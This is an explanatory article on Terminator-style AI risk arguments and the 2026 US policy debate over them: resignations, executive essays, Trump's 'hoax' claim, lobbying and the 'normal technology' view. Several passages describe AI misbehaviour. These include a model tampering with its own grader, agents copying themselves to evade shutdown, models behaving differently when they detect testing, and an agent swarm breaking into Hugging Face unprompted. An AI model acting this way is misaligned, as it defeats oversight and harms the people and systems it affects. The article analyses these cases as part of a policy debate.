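# Terminator-style scenarios in AI policy and the charge that fear is writing the rules

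## What a Terminator scenario is and why it matters in AI policy

A Terminator scenario is a story in which an artificial intelligence (AI) becomes conscious, turns hostile and wages war on humanity. The name comes from James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*. In arguments about AI policy, people also use the phrase for any claim that an AI system could escape human control, and this looser use causes most of the confusion. The absurdity of the film's plot is not evidence about whether software could ignore a shutdown command, and people who insist that the danger is nothing like the films may still be predicting human extinction. Both kinds of argument were common in the autumn of 2026, when the US president and the heads of several AI laboratories disagreed publicly about whether the danger was real.

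### The plot and its separate claims

In the film, the United States hands its defences to a computer network called Skynet. A soldier from 2029 explains that the network became intelligent, came to see all humans as a threat, including those on its own side, and started a nuclear war. Its machines then hunted the survivors. When the survivors were close to winning, Skynet sent a killing machine in human form back to 1984 to murder Sarah Connor before she could give birth to the son who would lead them.

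That plot contains at least five claims, each of which could be true without the others: the machine becomes conscious, it hates or fears people, it fights with robots and nuclear weapons, it changes overnight, and nobody can switch it off. The first and last owe more to the 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2*, than to the original film. The talk of self-awareness and the operators' failed attempt to shut the machine down both come from the sequel.

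Researchers who write about loss of control make a qualified version of the claim that an AI would resist being switched off, and mostly do without the other claims. Consciousness is the easiest to drop, because people can ask what a system will do without settling whether it has experiences. A chess player doesn't need to know whether a program enjoys winning to think about its next move. The program also guards its king without being afraid, so much of the claim about hatred and fear is unnecessary too. Instead of fear, technical writers appeal to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

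Warnings about losing control of AI need not involve robots either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is among the most prominent people to give such warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The scenario is alarming, but it doesn't involve anyone being shot. It was a forecast, and no such takeover had happened when he made it.

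The claim about sudden change is harder to dismiss because it has a real counterpart. Amodei writes that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process he and others call recursive self-improvement, and that if nobody checks it, it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems. That is much slower than in the film, where Skynet decides in an instant. But critics who call this the most film-like part of the case have a point, since it still describes progress that the people in charge can no longer control.

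An AI system could be hard to switch off even if it did not physically guard its own power supply. Operators might fail to notice in time that something is wrong, shut down one copy while others run elsewhere, or hesitate because they have come to depend on the system so heavily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats the odds of losing control of a model as something that developers can change. He argues that the outcome depends on how carefully they train the model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or legally required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

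People who give such warnings know that the film comparison hurts their credibility. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He said they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thought a backlash was inevitable. Yet his own essay opens with a scene from the science fiction film *Contact*.

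### The terms

People on all sides of the debate confuse the basic terms with one another. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest version of Anthropic's Claude.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal has a model write code to break into a hospital's records. Misalignment is a gap between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers intended. A model trained to solve programming problems is misaligned if it learns to tamper with the software that marks its answers, even if it never hurts anyone.

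Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A clear example would be an agent that copies itself onto outside servers and keeps working there after its operators shut down the original.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of essential systems. A cyberattack that left a large country without electricity for weeks would count. Existential risk, the extreme end of catastrophic risk, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered plague that left no survivors is one example.

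Misuse and misalignment are causes of harm, loss of control is an event, and catastrophic and existential risk describe the scale of harm. These can combine in several ways. A terrorist could use a perfectly obedient model to cause a catastrophe without anyone losing control of it, while a runaway agent might only run up a large bill. The Terminator shows one combination, in which a misaligned system, Skynet, escapes control and nearly wipes out humanity. A government that dismissed that scenario entirely would still have to consider the others.

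### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He also said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

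Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the resignation the next day by writing that Coxon was correct. He estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Stanciuc notes that Hubinger was describing the state of work he was responsible for.

According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Hubinger said that current models were not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN the same, saying that the worst they could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. Coxon feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reported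 that his resignation post had more than 115 million views. The reporter, not Coxon, drew the contrast with cinema, explaining that the worry was not an AI that wakes up and turns on people. According to NDTV, Coxon said that today's models can already detect when someone is testing them and change how they act because of it.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that two things had convinced him AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. The other was an attack in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, though no one had asked them to.

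He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where laws hinder such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, whatever its rivals did.

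Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting, and he rejected the 2023 calls for a pause. He argued that the models of that period were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment, so the extra time would have been wasted. He now thought that even a year or two of delay, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

Other laboratory heads agreed in general terms. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that weekend that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had also called for more government oversight. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most of this work depends on, had not called for more oversight and has described the risks as overblown.

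Donald Trump answered on Monday 14 September, posting that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that calls to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which he said the country already had. Later that day, he phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at the All-In Summit, a gathering of technology executives and investors in Los Angeles. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Huang put the call on speakerphone and Trump told an audience of thousands that "the robots will not be taking over."

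Trump's remarks respond directly to Hubinger, who had said explicitly that AI might kill everyone. Trump said it would not. Because serious people were making the claim he denied, it is hard to dismiss his remarks as a reply to a film. They are a weaker answer to Amodei, since the passages where Amodei explains his worries don't mention robots and the attack he cites had already happened.

Congress was in no hurry either: Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, refused to rush into legislation.

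Instead, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That same day, Trump ordered the federal government to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "AI". ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to put a board committee in charge of all this. None of these four measures limits the speed of development. The signatories agreed that it may make sense, over time, to turn the measures into law.

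Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that no court will enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed but told journalists it was only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, treated the matter as largely settled. In a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

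In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. On November 30 Amodei published his second essay, this time outlining legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible.

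Anthropic also took some steps alone. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on the next one. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay.

Some in the new majority think this falls well short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who responded to the essay the same night by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would impose such a ban.

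Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills in the new Congress, which sits from January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes a sharp turn from the outgoing Republican majority, which mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) points out that Trump can veto whatever Congress sends him, and the Democrats cannot override a veto without many Republican votes. Some Republicans may provide those votes. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds members of both parties behind bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a risk management framework, though it calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats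 set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still expected legislation to be hard to pass. Sanders has not given up on Trump, who he says "changes his mind every day".

### Three positions

Many critics of regulation say that AI rules are being driven by fear, and that this fear comes from film plots and from people who do not understand the technology. Others argue that AI is an important but ordinary technology, and that governments should treat it much as they have treated earlier ones. Those who side with Hubinger or Amodei argue that there are technical reasons to believe in catastrophic risk, and that the risk would exist even if Cameron had never made The Terminator.

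The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it concerns questions that evidence can help answer. Two of these are whether films and warnings change what the public wants from government, and whether fiction or ignorance shows in the text of the laws. Others are what tests and incidents reveal about existing systems, and how much to rely on a personal estimate like Hubinger's 10%. There is also the question of how much harm a mistake would do, since a legislature can act too early or too late, and the two errors are not equally harmful.

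## The case that fear is driving AI regulation

When Trump called AI takeover a hoax, he gave the bluntest version of a case that analysts, investors and columnists have made with more care. They want a light touch, meaning few new rules specifically for AI and a heavy burden of proof on anyone who asks for more. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place, and some would balk at parts of it. Assembled from their writings, it runs roughly as follows:

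1. Vivid stories, in films and in the news, make people think AI is more dangerous than it is.
2. Legislators respond to the danger that people perceive.
3. Legislators don't understand the technology well enough to correct the error.
4. Rules that come about this way miss the harm AI really does and block its benefits.
5. So legislators should wait until AI has demonstrably caused a harm before they write rules against it.

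The four premises are empirical, so evidence could show any of them to be false. The conclusion is advice, and it depends on an assumption its supporters rarely state, that harm will appear early enough and on a small enough scale for a country to recover and write the rule afterwards. That assumption is sensible for chatbots that flatter their users but not for an engineered plague, so anyone who wants legislators to wait in every case must also believe that AI won't help to cause anything of that kind.

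### How stories could distort the sense of danger

After President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, a contributor to Fox News argued in an op-ed that the Terminator should stay out of policy discussions. The writer said that most people have probably used AI but have thought about it only in the context of science fiction, so a film is everyone's shared reference point. The op-ed's main example was a thriller that Biden watched before signing the order. The writer added that fictional machines run on energy and materials that don't exist, and that nobody makes policy to deal with the magic in Harry Potter.

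The complaint predates the current alarm about AI. Almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) blamed the "relentless dystopianism" of modern novels, films and television for public and political ideas about AI, and looked back fondly on the helpful robot maid in *The Jetsons*.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, gave the most developed version of the argument that fear drives regulation. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), he argued that appeals to fear push lawmakers towards making inventors prove a technology safe before anyone may use it. He prefers what he calls permissionless innovation, in which people may experiment by default and the law deals with harms as they arise. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief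 executive, blames his own industry as well. In a podcast interview in January 2026, he said that respected people had done damage by telling science-fiction stories about the end of the world.

The psychology behind this is sound but limited. The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In a test reported in 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named it, asked people whether a letter such as K is more often the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose first, because *kitchen* comes to mind more easily than *make*, but K is more common as the third letter.

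No AI catastrophe has happened, but nearly everyone can remember a film of one. If people unconsciously treat the film as an example, the danger will seem more likely to them than it should. Judging risk by remembered examples can also lead to the opposite mistake, because people tend to neglect dangers that have no precedent. Few people worried much about pandemics in 2019, for example. So we can't tell from this heuristic alone whether the public fears AI too much or too little.

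In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how this error could spread from individuals to the public. Suppose a researcher resigns and posts that AI could kill everyone. A reader who knows nothing about AI takes the post as evidence, because the researcher presumably knows something, and shares it. Her friends have now heard the claim from two people, and her sharing it looks like confirmation even though she added no knowledge. Journalists cover the post because so many people are sharing it. The danger now comes to mind more easily, which makes it seem more likely, so more people repeat the claim.

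People with doubts then keep quiet to protect their reputations, because voicing doubt makes them look callous or bought, and the public sounds more unanimous than it is. By the time a legislator hears from constituents, voting against a bill is risky whatever the evidence for it. Kuran and Sunstein called people who deliberately start this process "availability entrepreneurs". One of their cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s helped to produce an expensive federal clean-up law, although Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence that the chemicals had made residents ill was weak.

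Critics of AI regulation often describe something similar without using the term. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, writes of a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings" and says that companies and commentators have learned to use people's taste for horror stories to win attention. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes Speaker Johnson as saying in September that "we've all seen this movie before." He said that someone creates a catastrophe, the media get worked up, and soon everybody says we will all be dead in ten years. Johnson assured reporters that we won't be. His reply treats the warning as a claim of certainty, but Hubinger had put the chance at above 10%.

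A cascade is a fair description of much of what happened in 2026. Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel who objects to the panic, noted in RealClearWorld that an entrepreneur's February essay comparing AI's coming disruption to Covid-19 drew more than 60 million views in two days. Coxon's resignation post later drew even more. But the theory explains the audience's fear better than it explains Coxon's and Hubinger's, because they weren't relying on strangers' posts to learn what the models could do. People inside a small research community may copy one another's fears too, but that claim would need its own evidence.

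Kuran and Sunstein also acknowledged that such campaigns sometimes do good. True beliefs spread by repetition and social pressure just as false ones do, so finding a cascade shows how people came to believe something, but not whether they are right. They did not recommend waiting, but wanted to insulate civil servants from waves of public demand and give everyone easy access to scientific information about risks.

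In his essay, Lewis traces today's fears to nuclear war, and to films such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove* that taught audiences to expect ruin from uncontrolled science. But he also insists that the nuclear danger was real and threatened human existence, so by his own account Hollywood spent decades dramatising a genuine threat.

### What legislators know and what they respond to

Legislators seem to notice public feeling about AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In the same article, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, said members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared the industry's money.

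Voters' complaints give the argument less support. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which are not part of the Terminator story. People can notice their electricity bills without relying on a mental shortcut. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), a campaign finance researcher at the watchdog Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much people despised the building of data centres and AI products nobody had asked for. He mentioned lost jobs next, and extinction last.

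Alarm has not produced much federal law. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the outgoing Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. Republican leaders declined to restrict AI development. The premise that legislators act on perceived danger fits some states better than it fits Congress.

Steven Greenhut is a credible source for the claim that legislators are out of their depth, partly because he isn't complacent about the technology. In *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, he describes asking a chatbot about a dispute he was having. Its answers favoured him and praised his patience, then turned harsh when he asked it to drop the flattery. It also kept repeating a false statement about a book, even after he told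 it he was the author.

Greenhut says these experiences helped him understand why people want chatbot rules. He still expects the rules California's governor recently signed to cause lawsuits over vague wording, delay useful products and protect large companies from start-ups. Legislators struggle to reform the Department of Motor Vehicles' computer system, he writes, so they have no hope of controlling systems that even their creators don't understand.

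If the developers can't explain how their models work, their promises to control those models deserve some doubt too. Yet in *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), Marc Hyden, also of the R Street Institute, recommends that the companies regulate themselves. He points out that they employ safety experts, and that Anthropic recently caught foreign adversaries trying to use its technology to build weapons. He concedes that executives find it easier to agree on safety than to act together on it.

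Buccino dislikes the panic as much as any of these writers, but he still wants binding rules now. He calls the idea that AI is too complex for traditional oversight "self-serving nonsense", because it would leave AI developers as the only people able to regulate AI. Aviation regulators don't need to build aircraft, he argues, and financial regulators don't need to run banks. He wants mandatory tests before federal agencies buy high-risk systems, with the transport, health and financial regulators each overseeing AI in their own fields.

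Others argue that the law already covers most of what matters. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, warns that rushed regulation is bad, and claims the support of Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. Khan only partly supports him. She wrote that AI is not exempt from existing laws, but also that officials "can and must pursue any new efforts" while enforcing those laws.

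The claim about lost benefits is the least developed part of the case. Lewis writes that norms for responsible AI, once they become law, will stifle economies and hurt poorer people more than elites. The Fox News contributor cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Both may be right about AI's value, but the forecast doesn't show how much of that value any particular law would take away.

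### The record of failed predictions

Critics also argue that because the many past predictions of doom have always been wrong, current ones probably are too. Hyden starts with the Maya calendar, which supposedly fixed the end of time at 21 December 2012, and with Greta Thunberg, who he says "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023". The second example is poor because Thunberg's 2018 post passed on a warning that humanity had five years to stop using fossil fuels, which is a deadline for acting rather than a date for the apocalypse.

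Lewis has better examples of failed forecasts. In 1964 a writer in *The New Republic* announced that the world had entered an age of famine, and in the early 1970s others called a population of 4 billion unsustainable. The population is now about 8 billion. The forecasters had assumed that nobody would find a solution, but the global famine never came, largely because farmers with better seeds and more fertiliser raised their harvests faster than the population grew. Famines have still killed millions in particular countries since then.

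His list of imaginary catastrophes also includes a forecast that he dismisses too quickly. In 2019 a pundit said the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time, and Lewis replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure is close to the number of deaths governments officially reported, but the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected in normal years, in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit's number may have been somewhat high, but he had warned of a deadly pandemic just before one arrived.

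The AI industry has its own record of forecasts. Jared Whitley, a columnist at Townhall, reports that Amodei said in 2024 that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, could arrive as early as 2025, and that he has since moved the date back. In his best-known essay of that year, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that it could arrive in 2026 but could also take much longer. It is fair to complain that a forecast this broad is very hard to get wrong.

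Amodei made a more precise forecast about programming in March 2025, when he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Whitley cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who later that year put the share closer to 50%, so Amodei missed his deadline. He was less wrong about the direction, because the share kept rising. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged that May, though this is the company's own count and covers only one employer, which is unusually enthusiastic about AI.

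Sceptics have also misjudged AI. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player, because winning would take general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Early in 2026, Buccino assured readers that AI "has no agency" and that its risks come from misuse, inadequate testing and bad incentives. OpenAI later called the July attack on Hugging Face the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Buccino could fairly blame inadequate testing for the attack, but his claim about agency is now harder to defend.

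Inferring that AI is safe from failed predictions has two problems. First, some predictions fail because people act on them. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases in fridges and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is recovering. Second, a forecast of human extinction can only be recorded as a failure, because nobody would be left to record a success. Past failures justify suspicion of anyone who is confident about a date, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a danger exists. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, so that forecast can't be counted as a failure for another year.

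### Who gains from the fear

Many critics think the alarm is self-serving as well as mistaken. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them in their own favour. Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. He also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

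The mechanism he has in mind is that expensive rules hurt small companies more than large ones. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for a $5 million audit. A company with $10 billion in revenue would barely notice, but the same audit would put a start-up with $6 million in the bank out of business. The large company might benefit overall, because losing a future competitor could be worth more to it than the price of the audit. Huang had made a related accusation in June 2025, when he said Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this.

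Economists have a model for alliances of this kind. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, then at the Federal Trade Commission, described two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists argued for the laws publicly on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers wanted the laws because closed shops meant more customers for illegal liquor. The two groups did not need to meet or even like each other.

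Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI, applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI regulation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source software. He thought the bootleggers usually win because they know what they want from the law and the Baptists are naive. He also argued that a program has no wants and cannot decide to kill anyone, a claim that doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

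Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, defended the company and that Amodei rejected the charge. Their most useful evidence was Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI act, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to choose a law that mostly exempts them, though it could still hope to shape the rules for its larger rivals.

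Sacks did not withdraw the charge. The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’* reports that when Amodei asked for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks told the companies to go ahead and pace themselves, and questioned whether their motives were "purely altruistic". Basu adds that Sacks and his co-hosts on the All-In podcast suggested the backlash was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, linked to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

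The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes Trump asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He finds it suspicious that companies want rules that would make them poorer, whereas Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules because they would make it richer. The same rule can't do both, so the accusation depends on which rule a company has asked for. Mild rules might help large companies and severe ones might ruin them, but neither man specifies which rules he means.

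One ordinary answer to Trump's question is that regulation can protect a market leader. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed a law that gave the federal government power over tobacco, and rivals complained that its advertising limits would lock in the company's lead. That example supports Sacks's view. Another answer is that companies may prefer formal regulation to what they have already. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes executives asking for a formal framework in June, after the government had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. They said this improvised regime was worse than anything Biden had proposed.

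Some companies may simply believe what they say. A company that fears both an accident and losing to its competitors has good reason to want a rule that slows everyone down.

### Money on both sides

The opponents of regulation have interests of their own. Huang sells AI chips, and Andreessen's firm owns stakes in AI companies. The New Republic points out that Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 show millions of dollars of share purchases in Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies with AI projects. According to Fortune (2026), technology billionaires persuaded him in May to postpone an executive order on AI. One worry was that a later administration could easily make the order's voluntary procedure mandatory.

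It is hard to tell which side lobbying money supports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Infobae lists the amounts in the companies' own filings as $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. These total only $5.79 million, and Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

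Anthropic, which has asked for regulation, spent almost as much as Nvidia, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Two networks of political committees have spent campaign money for opposite ends. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal rules. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave it $25 million, and that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Public First wants stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, Sledge reports, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

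UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's count from election filings. The count stops on 20 October and covers only federal candidates, which is one reason its figures are lower than the networks' totals.

| | For light federal rules | For stricter rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network total for the 2026 elections | At least $54 million (Leading the Future) | More than $63 million (Public First's own figure) | NDTV Profit |
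| Primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million | UA.News |
| General election, to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million | UA.News |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 | NDTV Profit |

The advocates of stricter rules therefore spent more, which weakens the view of them as outsiders fighting a rich industry, but it doesn't make them the stronger side. Leading the Future's success rate means little because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A bill must also get through the House, the Senate and the president's desk, as NDTV Profit observes, and a determined opponent can stop it at any of them.

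Both networks spent the most on a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost 39% to 35%. After OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

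Both sides have "bootleggers," who stand to profit, and probably "Baptists," who sincerely believe in the cause, since Thierer was defending free experimentation long before ChatGPT existed. The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit some of the most worried people. Coxon gave up money when he left Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist whose warnings Greenhut quotes, doesn't sell a frontier model.

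Even where the charge fits, the warning may still be true. Someone who sells smoke alarms has a motive to exaggerate the danger of fire, but others can check his claims by counting fires. His motive matters most when his word is the only evidence. Hubinger's 10% is close to that, because it is one man's judgement and nobody can check how he reached it. The break-in at Hugging Face, however, happened whether or not anyone at Anthropic stands to profit from it, and Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible.

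## The case for regulating AI as an ordinary technology

Many people who find talk of human extinction silly still want governments to regulate AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) mocks arguments about p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Its two writers have spent much of their careers arguing with environmentalists who expected technology to end in catastrophe. But they want governments to deal with AI's risks, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware.

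Two groups of scholars have developed this position much further. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, study how societies absorbed earlier technologies and expect AI to follow a similar path. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others focus on the people AI already harms. Both groups reject the apocalyptic framing, but for different reasons, and they would favor different laws.

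### Why AI could take decades to change much

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and that its effects will depend on how people and institutions adopt it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

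The argument for treating AI as an ordinary technology starts from the difference between inventing a capability and spreading its use. A laboratory invents a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, people adopt them, and finally organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Invention can speed up enormously without making the later stages much faster. Narayanan uses programming as an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference. Language models led to AI code editors, which individuals use to make simple apps, and eventually people might have software made for them alone.

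Electricity raised measured productivity little for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor didn't gain much. The large gains came after owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

Progress in AI is also slower when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar process of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people. Test scores often don't reflect this difficulty. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but we can infer very little from that about whether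 it could handle a client's case.

Chatbots seem to have spread much faster than electric motors did. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each. Their reply is reasonable for the whole population but not for every trade. Programmers at AI companies have adopted AI very quickly, if Anthropic is right that Claude writes most of the company's code. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from June 2026 on why coding agents haven't replaced software engineers and, they think, won't.

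Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, treats self-improvement as a central disagreement, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that designed a better AI every week would still have to wait for patients to finish a drug trial. They also thought researchers were nowhere close to self-improvement. A year later Amodei wrote that it had begun. If he is right, they misjudged the pace of research, but faster research on AI would not shorten the drug trial.

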